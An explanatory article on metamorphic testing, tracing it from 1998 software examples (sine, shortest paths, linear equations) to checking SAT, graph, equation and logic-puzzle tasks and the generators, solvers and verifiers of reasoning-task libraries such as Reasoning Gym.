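# Metamorphic Testing of Reasoning Tasks: Consistency Across Equivalent Problem Instances

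## Testing a program when the right answer is unknown

Metamorphic testing checks a program by running it on two or more related inputs and comparing the outputs with each other instead of with a known right answer. The method originated in software engineering in 1998, and researchers now also use it on language models. They rewrite a logic puzzle, an equation or a graph problem so that its answer stays the same or changes in a predictable way, then check whether the model's answer does the same. The method can also test the programs that generate these problems and mark the answers.

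### The test oracle problem

Testing a program means running it on an input and deciding whether the output is right. Software engineers call whatever makes that decision a test oracle. It might be a table of known answers, a formal specification, an older version of the program, or a person reading the screen. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, credits William Howden with introducing the term in 1978. Often no oracle exists, or using it takes too much time or money, and this is called the test oracle problem. When nothing else is available, the tester checks the output by hand. Barr and colleagues complain that researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, and that none of that work helps with checking the outputs.

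Many ordinary programs produce output that is hard to check independently, such as a compiler's translation of a long program or the sixth decimal place of a numerical integral. Testers usually rely on a few easy inputs whose answers they already know, and hope that the program is also right on the rest.

### Comparing outputs with each other

Suppose a program that computes the sine function returns 0.8415 for an input of 57.3 degrees. Without a table or a second program, the tester can't easily tell whether that is right. But sin(180 − x) = sin x for every x in degrees, so the tester can run the program again on 180 − 57.3 = 122.7 and check whether it returns the same number. *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) uses this example, with a second output of 0.8402. The two outputs should be equal, and the difference is too large to be rounding error, so the tester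 can conclude that the program is wrong without knowing the sine of 57.3 degrees.

An instance is one concrete problem, here a number whose sine the program should compute. The source instance is 57.3, and the follow-up instance, which the tester makes from it, is 122.7. The identity is a metamorphic relation, meaning a rule about how the correct outputs for related inputs must be related. A pair of outputs that breaks the rule is a violation.

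Most metamorphic relations have the following form, where f is the function that the program is supposed to compute:

If x and x′ are related by A, then f(x) and f(x′) are related by B.

For the sine, A is "x′ = π − x" and B is "the outputs are equal". The tester replaces f with the program P and checks whether B still holds. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a review of the method's first twenty years, defines a metamorphic relation more generally as a relation R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) over at least two inputs and their outputs. The relation must be a necessary property of f, one that follows from what f is.

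A metamorphic relation must involve at least two inputs, which excludes some useful checks. Sine always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that returns 1.3 is certainly faulty, but that check uses only one input at a time. B need not be equality. For example, if a database query asks for all records that meet at least one of three conditions, and the tester deletes one of the conditions, the new result must be a subset of the old one.

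### Shortest paths and linear equations

Chen, Cheung and Yiu first published the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), a technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Testers usually put a test aside when the program passes it, because it has revealed no error. Chen, Cheung and Yiu considered this wasteful. They proposed assuming that the program still contains an error and using the test's input and output to construct the next test. They called the method "metamorphic" because new tests evolve from old ones. They also pointed out that it works after a program's release, when the volume of data is so large that normally nobody verifies the outputs.

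One of its examples is the shortest path in an undirected graph. The program takes a start node x, an end node y and a graph with edge lengths, and returns a path and its length p. It is easy to confirm that the edges on the path exist, but hard to confirm that no shorter path does, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

The report offers two ways around this. In an undirected graph, any path can be walked backwards, so a query from y to x must return the same length p, though the path itself may differ if several are equally short. Alternatively, the tester can pick a node v in the middle of the returned path and run two queries, from x to v and from v to y, whose lengths must add up to p. If the sum is less than p, joining the two pieces gives a shorter route from x to y than the one returned. If it is more, at least one of the new pieces is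 longer than the corresponding stretch of the original path, so that piece isn't the shortest. Unlike swapping the endpoints, splitting the path also works in directed graphs. It doesn't quite fit the "if A then B" form, though, because the tester needs the source output to choose v and construct the follow-up instances.

Chen and colleagues try both relations on a program with a planted fault. A standard shortest-path program keeps, for every node, the shortest distance it has found so far. Each time it reaches a new node, it compares each old distance with the distance through that node and keeps the smaller. The faulty version leaves out the comparison and always overwrites the old distance. In their example, it returns a path of length 34, and checking either relation reveals the error.

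A triangle shows how this happens with less arithmetic. Let the edge a–b have length 1, b–c length 5 and a–c length 3. The shortest path from a to c is the direct edge. The faulty program reaches b first, overwrites the 3 with 1 + 5 = 6, and returns the path a, b, c with length 6. All the edges exist and the lengths add up, so the output looks fine. From c to a, the same program reaches a first and returns 3. Reversing the query therefore changes the length, which is one violation. Splitting the original path at b reveals another, because the program returns 1 from a to b and 4 from b to c (by way of a), for a total of 5 instead of 6.

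Another of the report's four examples is Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving a system of linear equations Ax = b, where A is a square table of coefficients, b is the column of right-hand sides and x is the list of unknowns. At each step the method chooses a pivot, a nonzero coefficient to divide by, and uses the pivot's row to eliminate one unknown from the other rows. The order of the equations doesn't affect their solution, so if the tester swaps two rows of A and the matching entries of b, the program must return the same x. Swapping columns i and j of A renumbers the unknowns, so the program must return the old solution with its ith and jth entries exchanged. The row swap tests invariance (the answer stays the same), and the column swap tests equivariance (the answer changes by a known rule).

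Metamorphic testing can be useful even for linear equations, where an oracle exists. The tester can substitute x back into the equations to see whether they hold, but this checks only the output at hand. Suppose a solver always takes the first coefficient of the first equation as its pivot and reports "no solution" when that coefficient is zero. Given x₁ + x₂ = 3 and then x₂ = 1, it returns x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, which substitution confirms, so this test does not reveal the fault. Given the same two equations in the other order, the solver reports that no solution exists.

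Metamorphic relations can also be used to generate new tests, whether or not there is another way to check the answers. Chen and colleagues report in the 2018 review that testers using these relations found new faults in three of the seven small programs in the Siemens suite, which software-testing researchers had used as a standard benchmark for two decades.

### What a violation proves

If the program were correct on both the source instance and the follow-up instance, the relation would hold. So when the relation fails, the program is wrong on at least one of them. The relation doesn't tell the tester which one. (In the sine example it happens to be the second: the sine of 57.3 degrees really is 0.8415 to four places.)

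This argument holds only if the relation is true of f, which the tester has to prove. For example, a tester who swaps the endpoints in a graph with one-way edges can report faults in a correct program. If the program uses decimal arithmetic, the tester also has to allow for rounding.

A relation that holds proves much less. A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x. A shortest-path program that returns double the true length passes both of the shortest-path checks on every graph, because doubled lengths are still the same in both directions and still add up. A further relation in the 1998 report would catch this error. The tester runs the program only on the stretch between the first and last middle nodes, reads the lengths of the two end edges off the graph, and compares the total with p. The total no longer matches p because only part of it is doubled.

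An experiment that Chen and colleagues describe in the 2004 paper shows how much the choice of relation matters. They had a faulty sine program that gave the right output for all five inputs one would naturally try (0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2). They then used each value as a source instance for ten different identities, and the program failed twenty-five of the fifty checks. It violated one identity on all five values and sin(π − x) = sin x on two. It never violated two others, including the familiar sin x = sin(x + 2π), so a tester who relied on that identity alone would have found nothing wrong.

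The same paper suggests that a relation is better at finding faults when the two executions it compares differ more. The experiment used 21 deliberately damaged versions of a shortest-path program, with 1,000 random pairs of instances for each. Swapping the endpoints revealed faults more often than any other relation tested, including relabelling the nodes of the graph. The paper's explanation is that after a relabelling the program goes through much the same search under different names, so it tends to make the same mistake twice, in which case the two outputs agree. Swapping the endpoints reverses the search. This explanation seems right insofar as comparing two runs can't reveal a mistake common to both, though the paper doesn't define the "difference between two executions".

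In a study of six programs that Chen and colleagues cite in their review, an average of three to six diverse relations per program was enough to find at least 90 percent of the faults that a full oracle could have found. However, Chen and colleagues caution that most experiments of this kind use small or medium-sized programs, or cover only one field of application. No number of relations can fully replace an oracle, since each is only a necessary condition for correctness.

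### The parts of a generated reasoning task

Programs now generate much of the material that developers use to train and test language models on reasoning. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a software library of the same name that offers over 100 program-generated tasks, from algebra and logic to graphs and games. The library is mainly intended for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rather than a person scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

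One of the simpler tasks is counting legs. The library's README file, *reasoning gym*, prints a question about how many legs there are in total on 1 crab, 2 lobsters, 1 human, 1 cow and 1 bee, and beside it the stored answer, 42. Several separate pieces of work go into such a question:

- The generator takes a random seed and some difficulty settings and picks the animals and their numbers.
- The text template turns that choice into an English sentence.
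- The reference solver computes the answer that the library stores with the instance. Here it only has to multiply and add; in other tasks it has to search.
- The verifier receives somebody's answer along with the stored instance and returns a score.
- The policy is the language model that reads the sentence and answers. (The word comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for what to do in each situation.)

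Any step between these parts can also fail. The documentation page *reasoning gym env* describes a training library that uses Reasoning Gym, where a parser must first extract the answer from the model's response.

A program produces the stored answer, the wording of the question and the score, so the stored answer can be wrong even though it looks like the oracle that was missing in the earlier examples. If the model answers 40 and the library has 42, the error may be in the model, the solver, or a template that left out an animal. Metamorphic relations can test each of these parts separately.

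Another Reasoning Gym task connects very directly to the 1998 work. It draws a maze in keyboard characters, some standing for walls and some for open squares, and asks for the minimum number of steps from a start symbol to a goal symbol. In one nine-by-nine maze, the answer is 10. This is the shortest-path problem again, in an undirected graph whose edges all have length 1, so swapping the start and the goal must leave the answer at 10.

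| Part | What must hold when start and goal trade places |
|---|---|
| Generator | Any check it uses to throw out unsolvable mazes accepts both mazes or neither |
| Text template | Writing out the swapped maze gives the same text as exchanging the two symbols in the original drawing |
| Reference solver | It returns the same number of steps for both mazes |
| Verifier | It gives "10" full credit on both mazes and "12" on neither |
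| Policy | It gives the same answer to both questions |

The template's row is perhaps the least obvious. Suppose the template mixes up rows and columns when it draws the goal but not when it draws the start. The solver works on the maze in memory, so the stored answer is correct for that maze, but the drawing given to the model shows a different one. Swapping the two symbols in the drawing then gives a different picture from drawing the maze with its start and goal swapped, unless both cells lie on the diagonal. This difference reveals the fault without anyone having to solve the maze.

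Some changes to a question also change its answer. One puzzle in *rg zebra puzzles instruct 100k*, a collection of Reasoning Gym logic puzzles, describes four people in four houses and has the stored answer "bob". If a tester renames Bob to Carlos throughout the puzzle, both the solver and the model must return "carlos". If the tester forgets to update the stored answer, the verifier will mark a correct response wrong.

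The reasoning in every row of the table is the same as for the sine program. Whether the program P is forty lines of code or a neural network with billions of parameters, a violation means that P is wrong on at least one of the two instances. Language models add a complication because they usually draw their answers partly at random, so a model may answer 10 and then 12 to the same question. A violation still proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but it doesn't by itself prove that the swap affected the answer.

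The tester's goal is also somewhat different. Stojanovski and colleagues divide the settings of their generators into three groups, and describe one of these, the "stylistic" settings such as variable names and number formats, as changing the presentation of a problem without affecting its difficulty. This is true by construction for a solver that never sees the names, but a language model reads them, so testers have to find out by experiment whether they make a problem harder for the model.

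## Transformations that keep the answer or change it predictably

Swapping the start and goal of a maze leaves the number of steps alone, while renaming Bob to Carlos in a logic puzzle changes the answer from "bob" to "carlos". A pair of equations covers both cases. Let x be an instance, g a transformation, gx the follow-up instance that g makes from x, and f(x) the correct answer to x. The answer is invariant under g if

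f(gx) = f(x)

and equivariant if

f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x).

Here ρ(g) is the change to the answer that corresponds to g. In the puzzle, g replaces "Bob" with "Carlos" throughout the text, and ρ(g) does the same to the answer. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) leaves the answer unchanged, as *Some observations on the ambivalent role of symmetries in Bayesian inference problems* (2025) points out. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) uses this notation for rewriting a language model's prompts, where ρ(g) permutes the possible answers.

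Most of the transformations below form a group. Applying two in succession gives another member of the group, one member changes nothing, and every member g has an inverse g⁻¹ that undoes it. Testers can therefore prove a few simple relations and chain them into thousands of others. They can also convert a program's answer y to the transformed problem gx into the corresponding answer to x, which is ρ(g)⁻¹y, where ρ(g) is the change that g makes to the correct answer.

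Some neural networks satisfy such equations by design. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) proves that when its architecture is given a renamed input, translating the output back to the original names gives the original output. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a similar result for permuting a puzzle's symbols. Ordinary language models have no such proof, so testers have to check whether their outputs satisfy the equations.

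### Boolean satisfiability

The task in a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true. The formula usually consists of clauses joined by "and" (∧). Each clause consists of literals joined by "or" (∨), and a literal is a variable, such as a, or its negation, ¬a. A choice that makes the formula true is called a satisfying assignment. It is a witness, meaning an answer that gives a solution.

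Biere and Heule (2019), in *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, use three transformations that organisers of solver competitions had applied before them:

- Renaming variables. The tester gives every variable a new name, and no two variables the same one. A satisfying assignment for the old formula satisfies the new one once each value moves to the variable's new name.
- Reordering. "And" and "or" don't depend on order, so the tester can shuffle the clauses, and also the literals within a clause. The witness stays as it is.
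- Flipping signs. The tester picks a variable b and exchanges b and ¬b everywhere. In the witness, b takes the opposite value.

Renaming variables is guaranteed to preserve satisfiability only if different variables keep different names. For example, a ∧ ¬b is satisfiable, but renaming b to a produces a ∧ ¬a, which isn't. Likewise, flipping only some occurrences of b produces a different problem, which may have a different answer.

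Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, proves that renaming and reordering preserve satisfiability. Composing a satisfying assignment for the original formula with the inverse of the renaming gives a satisfying assignment for the new formula, and the same argument works in the other direction. For a formula with no solution, the proof also shows that renaming the variables in every step of a refutation (a step-by-step derivation of a contradiction) gives a refutation of the renamed formula.

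Sign flips read more naturally in words than in symbols. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) turn clauses into statements about people on two teams, with red standing for true and blue for false. The clause ¬a ∨ b becomes "either a is on the blue team or b is on the red ..." Flipping the sign of b swaps red and blue wherever b's team is mentioned and leaves everyone else's colours unchanged.

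Es-sebbani and colleagues also use transformations that make the formula larger. One joins a formula to a copy of itself with every variable renamed. The combined formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is, so the yes-or-no answer stays the same. If the task is to count solutions, the answer changes from M to M², because any solution of one half can be combined with any solution of the other.

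### One formula in full

Consider the formula

(a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c).

If a is true, the third clause forces c to be false, and then the second forces b to be true. If a is false, the first clause forces b to be false, and then the second forces c to be true. The two solutions are therefore TTF and FFT, with values listed in the order a, b, c.

Flipping the sign of b gives

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c),

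whose solutions are TFF and FTT. These are the old solutions with the middle letter changed.

Suppose a solver returns TTF for the first formula and FTT for the second. The tester flips the middle letter of FTT to translate it back and gets FFT. FFT differs from the first answer, but it also satisfies the original formula, as the tester can confirm by substituting it into the three clauses, so the solver has made no mistake. If the solver had returned TTF for the second formula too, the translation would be TFF, which makes b ∨ c false, and the tester would have found a fault.

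The tester could also substitute FTT directly into the flipped formula. Doing both checks is worthwhile because a disagreement means the code that flips signs or translates witnesses is wrong.

No deterministic solver can always return matching strings. Replacing a with ¬b, b with ¬a and c with ¬c in the original formula turns the first clause into ¬b ∨ a, the second into ¬a ∨ ¬c, and the third into b ∨ c. After reordering, this is the original formula again, character for character, so a deterministic solver must return the same assignment as before. But the rule for translating witnesses turns TTF into FFT and FFT into TTF, so to return matching strings the solver would have to return the other solution for identical input, which is impossible.

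Equivariance holds if f(x) is the set of all solutions instead of a single one. The set {TTF, FFT} maps onto itself under the replacement above, and onto {TFF, FTT} when b changes sign. The right test is whether the translated witness belongs to the set. For SAT, the tester can check this by substitution, without listing the set.

### Counting the presentations

The three variables in this problem can trade names in 3! = 6 ways, and each can keep or change its sign, which gives 3!·2³ = 48 renamings with sign flips. The three clauses can appear in 3! orders, and the two literals in each clause can appear in two orders, which gives 3!·2³ = 48 reorderings. Combining each renaming with each reordering gives 48·48 = 2,304 operations for rewriting the problem.

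The 2,304 operations produce only 384 distinct strings, because six of the 48 renamings with sign flips turn the formula into itself, apart from order. These six include the renaming that changes nothing, the replacement above, and one that replaces a with b, b with ¬c and c with ¬a, which turns each clause into the next one. Each string therefore arises from six different operations, and 2,304/6 = 384.

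A tester who ran all 2,304 operations would thus give a solver every string six times. For formulas this small, it makes sense to remove duplicates before counting how often a program fails. Larger formulas allow many more transformations. With ten variables, there are already 10!·2¹⁰ renamings with sign flips, about 3.7 billion.

However, a problem can still be recognisable even when there are many ways to present it. Weber's *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks* studies a yearly competition for SMT solvers, programs that handle formulas involving numbers and functions as well as true/false values. The competition draws its problems from a public library, so a cheating program could look up the answers. To prevent this, the organisers renamed everything x1, x2 and so on in order of appearance, shuffled the parts whose order doesn't matter, and randomly rewrote comparisons such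 as x < y as y > x.

Weber undid the disguise by sorting what the organisers had shuffled and comparing the result with a sorted copy of the library. The resulting "solver" answered all 154,238 problems of the 2015 competition correctly in 7,729 seconds. The best genuine competitor on each problem took a total of 1,721,874 seconds, including time on problems that none of them finished. The disguise was weak because the new names were predictable. Weber proposes permuting them at random, and he proves that recognising a problem then becomes as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

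The same precaution seems sensible for language models, which may have seen a published problem during training. The sorting program is also legitimately useful for finding duplicates. Among 196,375 library problems, Weber found 21,084 exact duplicates before sorting and 30,799 after. For 119 problems with no recorded answer, the library contained an equivalent problem with a known answer.

### Graphs

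The numbers on a graph's nodes are usually arbitrary. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Serialization*, write the consequences in terms of the adjacency matrix A, a table with an entry in row i and column j for the edge between nodes i and j. Renumbering the nodes moves the rows and columns of A in the same way. In symbols, A becomes PAPᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix (a table of zeros and ones that reorders rows) and Pᵀ is its mirror image, which reorders columns to match. For a question about the whole graph, the correct answer f satisfies

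f(PAPᵀ) = f(A),

and for a question that asks for a value at every node,

f(PAPᵀ) = P f(A).

Reordering the nodes of a graph, for example, leaves the number of edges unchanged but reorders the list of each node's neighbour count in the same way.

If the question names particular nodes, the tester needs to renumber them in the question too. Suppose the shortest path from node 1 to node 3 is 1, 2, 3, and the tester renumbers 1 as 3, 2 as 1 and 3 as 2. The new question is to find the shortest path from 3 to 2, and the translated witness is 3, 1, 2.

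The program may return a different path that is equally short, so the tester again translates the path back and checks that its edges exist in the source instance. A valid path isn't necessarily the shortest, so the tester also checks that its length equals the length of the path returned for the source instance. If the new path is valid but shorter, the program was wrong on the source instance.

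Reordering the list of edges does not change the graph, so a witness for the original instance is also valid, as written, for the reordered one. The tester can also write the edge (1, 2) as (2, 1) if the graph is undirected, but doing so in a directed graph would reverse the edge.

Renumbering can accidentally make two of these changes at once, because a list of edges in numerical order is generally out of order afterwards. If a program then fails, either change may be the cause. Herbst and colleagues sort the edges again after renumbering, which separates the effect of new labels from that of a shuffled list. They treat the file format as a separate choice, since one can write the same edges as plain text, JSON (a common data format) or Python code.

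### Equations

For a system of linear equations, the 1998 report on metamorphic testing used row swaps, which leave the solution unchanged, and column swaps, which exchange two of its entries. Scaling gives more relations. Let the system be Ax = b with a single solution x, and let k be any nonzero number.

| Change to the system | Correct new solution |
|---|---|
| Multiply both sides of one equation by k | x |
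| Multiply every right-hand side by k | kx |
| Multiply column j of A by k | x with its jth entry divided by k |

Multiplying an equation by a nonzero k doesn't change the solution, because dividing by k recovers the original equation. With k = 0, the equation would become 0 = 0 and lose its information. The relation in the second row of the table follows from A(kx) = k(Ax) = kb. Scaling a column amounts to measuring one unknown in different units. With k = 0.01, a length of 2 metres becomes 200 centimetres. As another example, the system x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₂ = 1 has the solution (2, 1). Doubling its second column gives x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 and 2x₂ = 1, which has the solution (2, 0.5).

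If a system has infinitely many solutions, two correct programs may return different ones, so the tester has to translate the returned solution back and substitute it into the original equations, as with SAT. With floating-point arithmetic, it helps to choose a power of two for k, because computers store numbers in binary. Multiplying by 2 or 4 normally introduces no rounding error, whereas multiplying by 3 may.

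These relations hold only for exact solutions. Suppose two measurements give the contradictory equations x = 0 and x = 2, and the program returns the least-squares fit, x = 1, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. Multiplying the second equation by 3 gives 3x = 6, which has the same exact solution, but its squared error now counts nine times as much, so the best fit moves to 1.8. A tester who expected 1 would report a fault in a correct program.

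Nonlinear equations and inequalities need similar care. Squaring both sides of x = 3 gives x² = 9, which also has the solution −3. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses its direction.

### Logic puzzles

A logic puzzle is a list of statements that must all hold, so it is much like a list of clauses. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that give some premises and a conclusion and ask whether the conclusion follows. The correct answer is "True" if the conclusion holds in every situation in which the premises hold, "False" if its negation does, and "Unknown" otherwise. The paper's 20 relations, covered in a later section, include both renaming and reordering.

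Renaming works because, under this definition, a conclusion follows only if it holds under every possible interpretation of the names, so their usual meaning doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows. Replacing "TikTok" with "object a" and "social media application" with "property P" only relabels the interpretations. The answer "True" stays "True", but an answer to a question such as "who owns the fish?" has to change along with the names.

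Zhou and colleagues require the new name to be fresh, meaning it doesn't already occur in the puzzle. If a tester renames Bob to Carlos in a puzzle that already has a Carlos, the two people merge into one. The tester can swap the names Bob and Carlos if both replacements are made at the same time.

Reordering the statements keeps the answer the same if each one makes sense on its own. It can fail for "Ann lives in the first house. She owns a cat", because "she" may refer to someone else after the second sentence is moved. It also fails for puzzles where a statement refers to "the previous clue" or "statement 2", unless the tester updates the reference.

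### When the answer depends on the labels

Some questions depend on the labels in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose the SAT task asks for the first solution in dictionary order, with F before T. For the formula above, this is FFT. After flipping the sign of b, the first solution is FTT, which translates back to FFT, so the relation holds. But flipping a instead gives the solutions FTF and TFT. The first is FTF, which translates back to TTF, a valid solution to the original formula but not the first one. The relation is therefore invalid, even though it holds when b is flipped.

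Graph algorithms often have this problem because they must choose between equally good nodes. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) presents 30 textbook algorithms for neural networks to imitate. Every node has a position value, and when the choice between nodes is arbitrary, the algorithms pick the one with the smaller value. Each instance therefore has a single expected output, which may depend on how the nodes are numbered.

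In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024) note that renumbering a graph's nodes may make a correct depth-first search answer incorrect, whereas shortest paths remain correct. Depth-first search follows edges as far as it can, then backs up, and restarts elsewhere when it gets stuck. They allowed the search to follow edges in any order but required each restart to begin at the lowest-numbered unvisited node, which depends on the numbering.

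A graph with two nodes is enough to show this. Suppose its only edge leads from node 2 to node 1. The search starts at 1, which has no outgoing edge, and restarts at 2, so neither node is the other's parent. If the numbers are swapped, the edge leads from 1 to 2, and the search follows it, making 1 the parent of 2. Swapping the numbers in the old answer still gives two separate nodes, which is wrong for the new graph.

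One repair is to accept every answer that some tie-breaking rule would allow. Another is to include the rule in the question, as a list giving the order in which the search should prefer nodes, and to rename that list along with the graph. In the CLRS benchmark, this would mean moving each node's position value with it instead of assigning new values. *Pretrain on Small Synthetic Data, Scale Large for Free* (2026) describes a neural network that learns logical rules. Its procedure selects all tied candidates, because breaking ties by index would destroy equivariance under renaming.

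Names can also carry meaning that the question relies on. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) identifies the admissible permutations of tokens (the units of text that a language model reads) as those that preserve the relation between the tokens. In a puzzle about days of the week where the only relation is "the day after", there are 7! = 5,040 ways to permute the names of the days, but only the seven that shift every day by the same amount preserve the relation. Even those shifts can fail if a clue mentions the weekend. Similarly, reversing a row of houses preserves "next to", but the tester has to change "left of" to "right of".

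### Paraphrases that shift the logic

Rewording a problem in ordinary language is riskier than renaming its symbols. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the premise is "My car has four wheels" and the conclusion is "I own a car". A language model answers "Yes". A rewording that replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the premise looks harmless, but a vehicle with four wheels might be a quad bike, so the conclusion no longer follows. The model changes its answer to "Unknown", which is right, and a tester who expects the same answer twice would record a violation. (The section on measuring a model's consistency reports how often paraphrases cause such false alarms.)

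Zhou and colleagues change the logical formula first, then have a language model translate it into English. The translation can still introduce errors, so they audit a sample. Es-sebbani and colleagues mostly use fixed sentence patterns, from which a program can recover the original clause. For a freer version, a language model writes a short paragraph for each clause, and a language-model check extracts the two people involved and whether each statement about them is positive or negative. If the result doesn't match the clause, the model tries again, up to three times, before a fixed pattern is used instead. About 95 percent of the clauses passed at the first attempt, and 3.3 percent needed the fallback. These figures are encouraging, but the check would miss an error if the checking model misread a sentence in the same way as the writing model.

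Fixed patterns can also be ambiguous. In logic, a ∨ b allows both to be true, but many people read "either … or" as excluding that. The formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b) is satisfied exactly when a is true, whatever the value of b. On the exclusive reading, the first clause requires a and b to differ and the second requires them to be equal, so there is no solution. The instructions have to state which reading applies, or a model may correctly solve a different problem from the one intended.

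### Deciding whether the relation or the program is wrong

In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) looked for invalid relations by experiment. They ran a simple, correct calculator on 100 random pairs of digits from 0 to 9. Under one relation, multiplying both inputs by a constant greater than 1 should increase the result. For addition, this held on 99 percent of the pairs and failed when both digits were 0, because the result stays 0. Under another relation, adding the same constant to both inputs should leave the result unchanged. This is true of subtraction, but it failed every time for addition.

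Their method searches the records of such runs for conditions under which a relation fails, and a person then decides what the pattern means. This is useful for finding forgotten special cases, but it can't replace a proof. Duque-Torres and colleagues assume that a relation doesn't apply if it fails on every input, but a thoroughly broken program can also violate a valid relation on every input. And because they drew only digits from 0 to 9, they could not discover that the multiplication relation also fails for negative numbers. For example, −1 + −2 is −3, and doubling both inputs lowers the result to −6.

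### Equal answers and equal difficulty

A valid relation guarantees that the correct answers correspond. It doesn't guarantee that they are equally easy to find.

Renaming and reordering do preserve difficulty in one sense. Besides satisfiability, Verma's proof shows that they preserve the length of the shortest refutation by resolution, a standard way of combining clauses until they yield a contradiction. It shows the same for the smallest possible width, where width is the size of the largest clause in a refutation. But a solver doesn't necessarily find the shortest refutation, and how long it searches can depend on how the formula is written.

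Biere and Heule measured the effect of scrambling on seven leading SAT solvers, running each on the original and 19 scrambled versions of the problems from two competitions. On the 350 problems of the 2017 competition, the most sensitive solver, CaDiCaL, solved 180 in their original form and about 175 on average across the versions. Scrambling usually hurt performance, but one solver solved ten more problems than before when clauses moved only a short distance from their original places. Biere and Heule remark that many papers would present a gain of that size as evidence for a new technique. Scrambling hardly changed the ranking of the solvers.

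Presentation matters, possibly because people who turn a practical problem into a formula tend to number the variables in a meaningful order, and solvers often try variables in that order. Early solvers always tried "false" first, which suited the way people usually write such problems. Randomly renaming variables and flipping their signs removes both advantages.

Even a single kind of change can affect a solver's performance. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) reports an experiment in which the only change was shuffling the assertions, the separate statements that make up an SMT problem. Most groups of problems contained few unstable ones. But in one group of hard problems, 29 percent were unstable for the solver Z3, and the standard deviation of its running time was 0.61 times the mean. For another solver, cvc5, the figures were 9 percent and 0.06.

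Shuffling the edges of a graph given as text makes the problem more work to solve. Herbst and colleagues show a graph with 19 nodes and 33 edges. The sorted list puts seven of the eight edges at node 5 together, and the other, (4, 5), comes a little earlier. In a shuffled list they may be anywhere, so someone looking for the neighbours of node 5 has to read all 33 entries, and do so again for the next node, unless they sort the list first. Renumbering the nodes and sorting again adds no such work. Herbst and colleagues therefore expect shuffled edges, unlike new labels, to cause lasting differences in performance. The section on graph problems gives the measurements.

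If a model answers correctly from the sorted list and wrongly from the shuffled one, the second answer is still a mistake, because the graph is the same. But a lower average score on shuffled lists doesn't show that the model relies on memorised patterns. A model that follows a sound procedure but occasionally slips would also do worse when the procedure takes more steps. To separate the two explanations, the tester can shuffle the source instance too, so that neither version has the advantage of a sorted list.

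## Finding faults in generators and reference solvers

A generator can produce a million instances overnight, far too many for anyone to check by hand. Their stored answers are right only if the reference solver is right, so it makes sense to test the solver before any model sees the instances. The procedure is short:

1. Draw an instance x from the generator, and record the seed and settings so that anyone can draw it again.
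2. Choose a transformation g and apply it to the structured form of x, meaning the graph, formula or table that the program holds in memory before it writes any text. The result is gx.
3. Run the reference solver on x and on gx.
4. Translate the second answer back by undoing the change that g makes to correct answers.
5. Compare. Two numbers, or two yes-or-no answers, must be equal. If the answer is a witness, check the translated witness against x.
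6. If the comparison fails, shrink x. Delete a node, an edge or a clause, build a new gx from the smaller instance, and run the solver on both again. Keep the deletion if the relation still fails, and stop when no further deletion works.

Shrinking a failing instance doesn't require an answer key. If the relation applies to the smaller instance, a correct solver would satisfy it whatever the right answer is, so a violation still proves a fault. But deleting a clue from a logic puzzle may leave it with two solutions, and a correct solver could then violate the relation by returning one solution before a renaming and the other after it.

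### Locating the fault

A change to the structured form doesn't involve any text, so if the two answers disagree, the fault is in the solver or in the code that transforms instances and translates answers. A quick test of the transformation code is to apply g to x and then apply the inverse of g, which should return x exactly.

If the solver passes, the tester can check the text template next by producing the same follow-up question in two ways. The first is to transform the structured form of x and have the template write it out. The second is to replace the names directly in the finished text of x. The two texts should match. If they don't, the fault is probably in the template, as with the maze whose goal the template drew in the wrong place.

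For the parser, the tester puts the stored answers to x and gx into mock responses and checks that the parser extracts what went in. Suppose it reads only the first digit after the word "answer". It handles node 2 correctly, but if the tester renames node 2 to 12, it returns 1. (The verifier comes after the parser, and the next section covers its faults.)

A tester who only rewrites the finished question and looks at the final score can't tell these cases apart.

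### A solver that stores edges one way

Suppose a shortest-path solver for undirected graphs stores each edge only from the smaller node label to the larger. It is given a graph with the edges 1–3 and 2–3 and has to find the distance from node 1 to node 2. The search goes from 1 to 3 and stops there, because the solver has stored no edge that leads out of 3. It reports that node 2 is unreachable, when the correct distance is 2.

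Swapping the labels 2 and 3 everywhere, including in the question, changes the edges to 1–2 and 2–3, and the question now asks for the distance from 1 to 3. Both edges now lead from a smaller label to a larger one, and the solver finds the distance 2. Relabelling can't change a distance, so the change in the solver's answer is a violation.

The choice of swap was lucky. The three nodes can be labelled in six ways, and the solver finds the path in only one of them, where the labels increase from start to goal. A random relabelling of the source instance therefore reveals the fault with probability 1/6, and ten independent relabellings all miss it about 16 percent of the time.

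Swapping the start and the goal is more dependable in this case. Whenever the solver finds a route, the labels rise along it, so the solver can't find a route back. But on the source instance above, it wrongly reports "unreachable" in both directions, so the swap doesn't reveal the fault.

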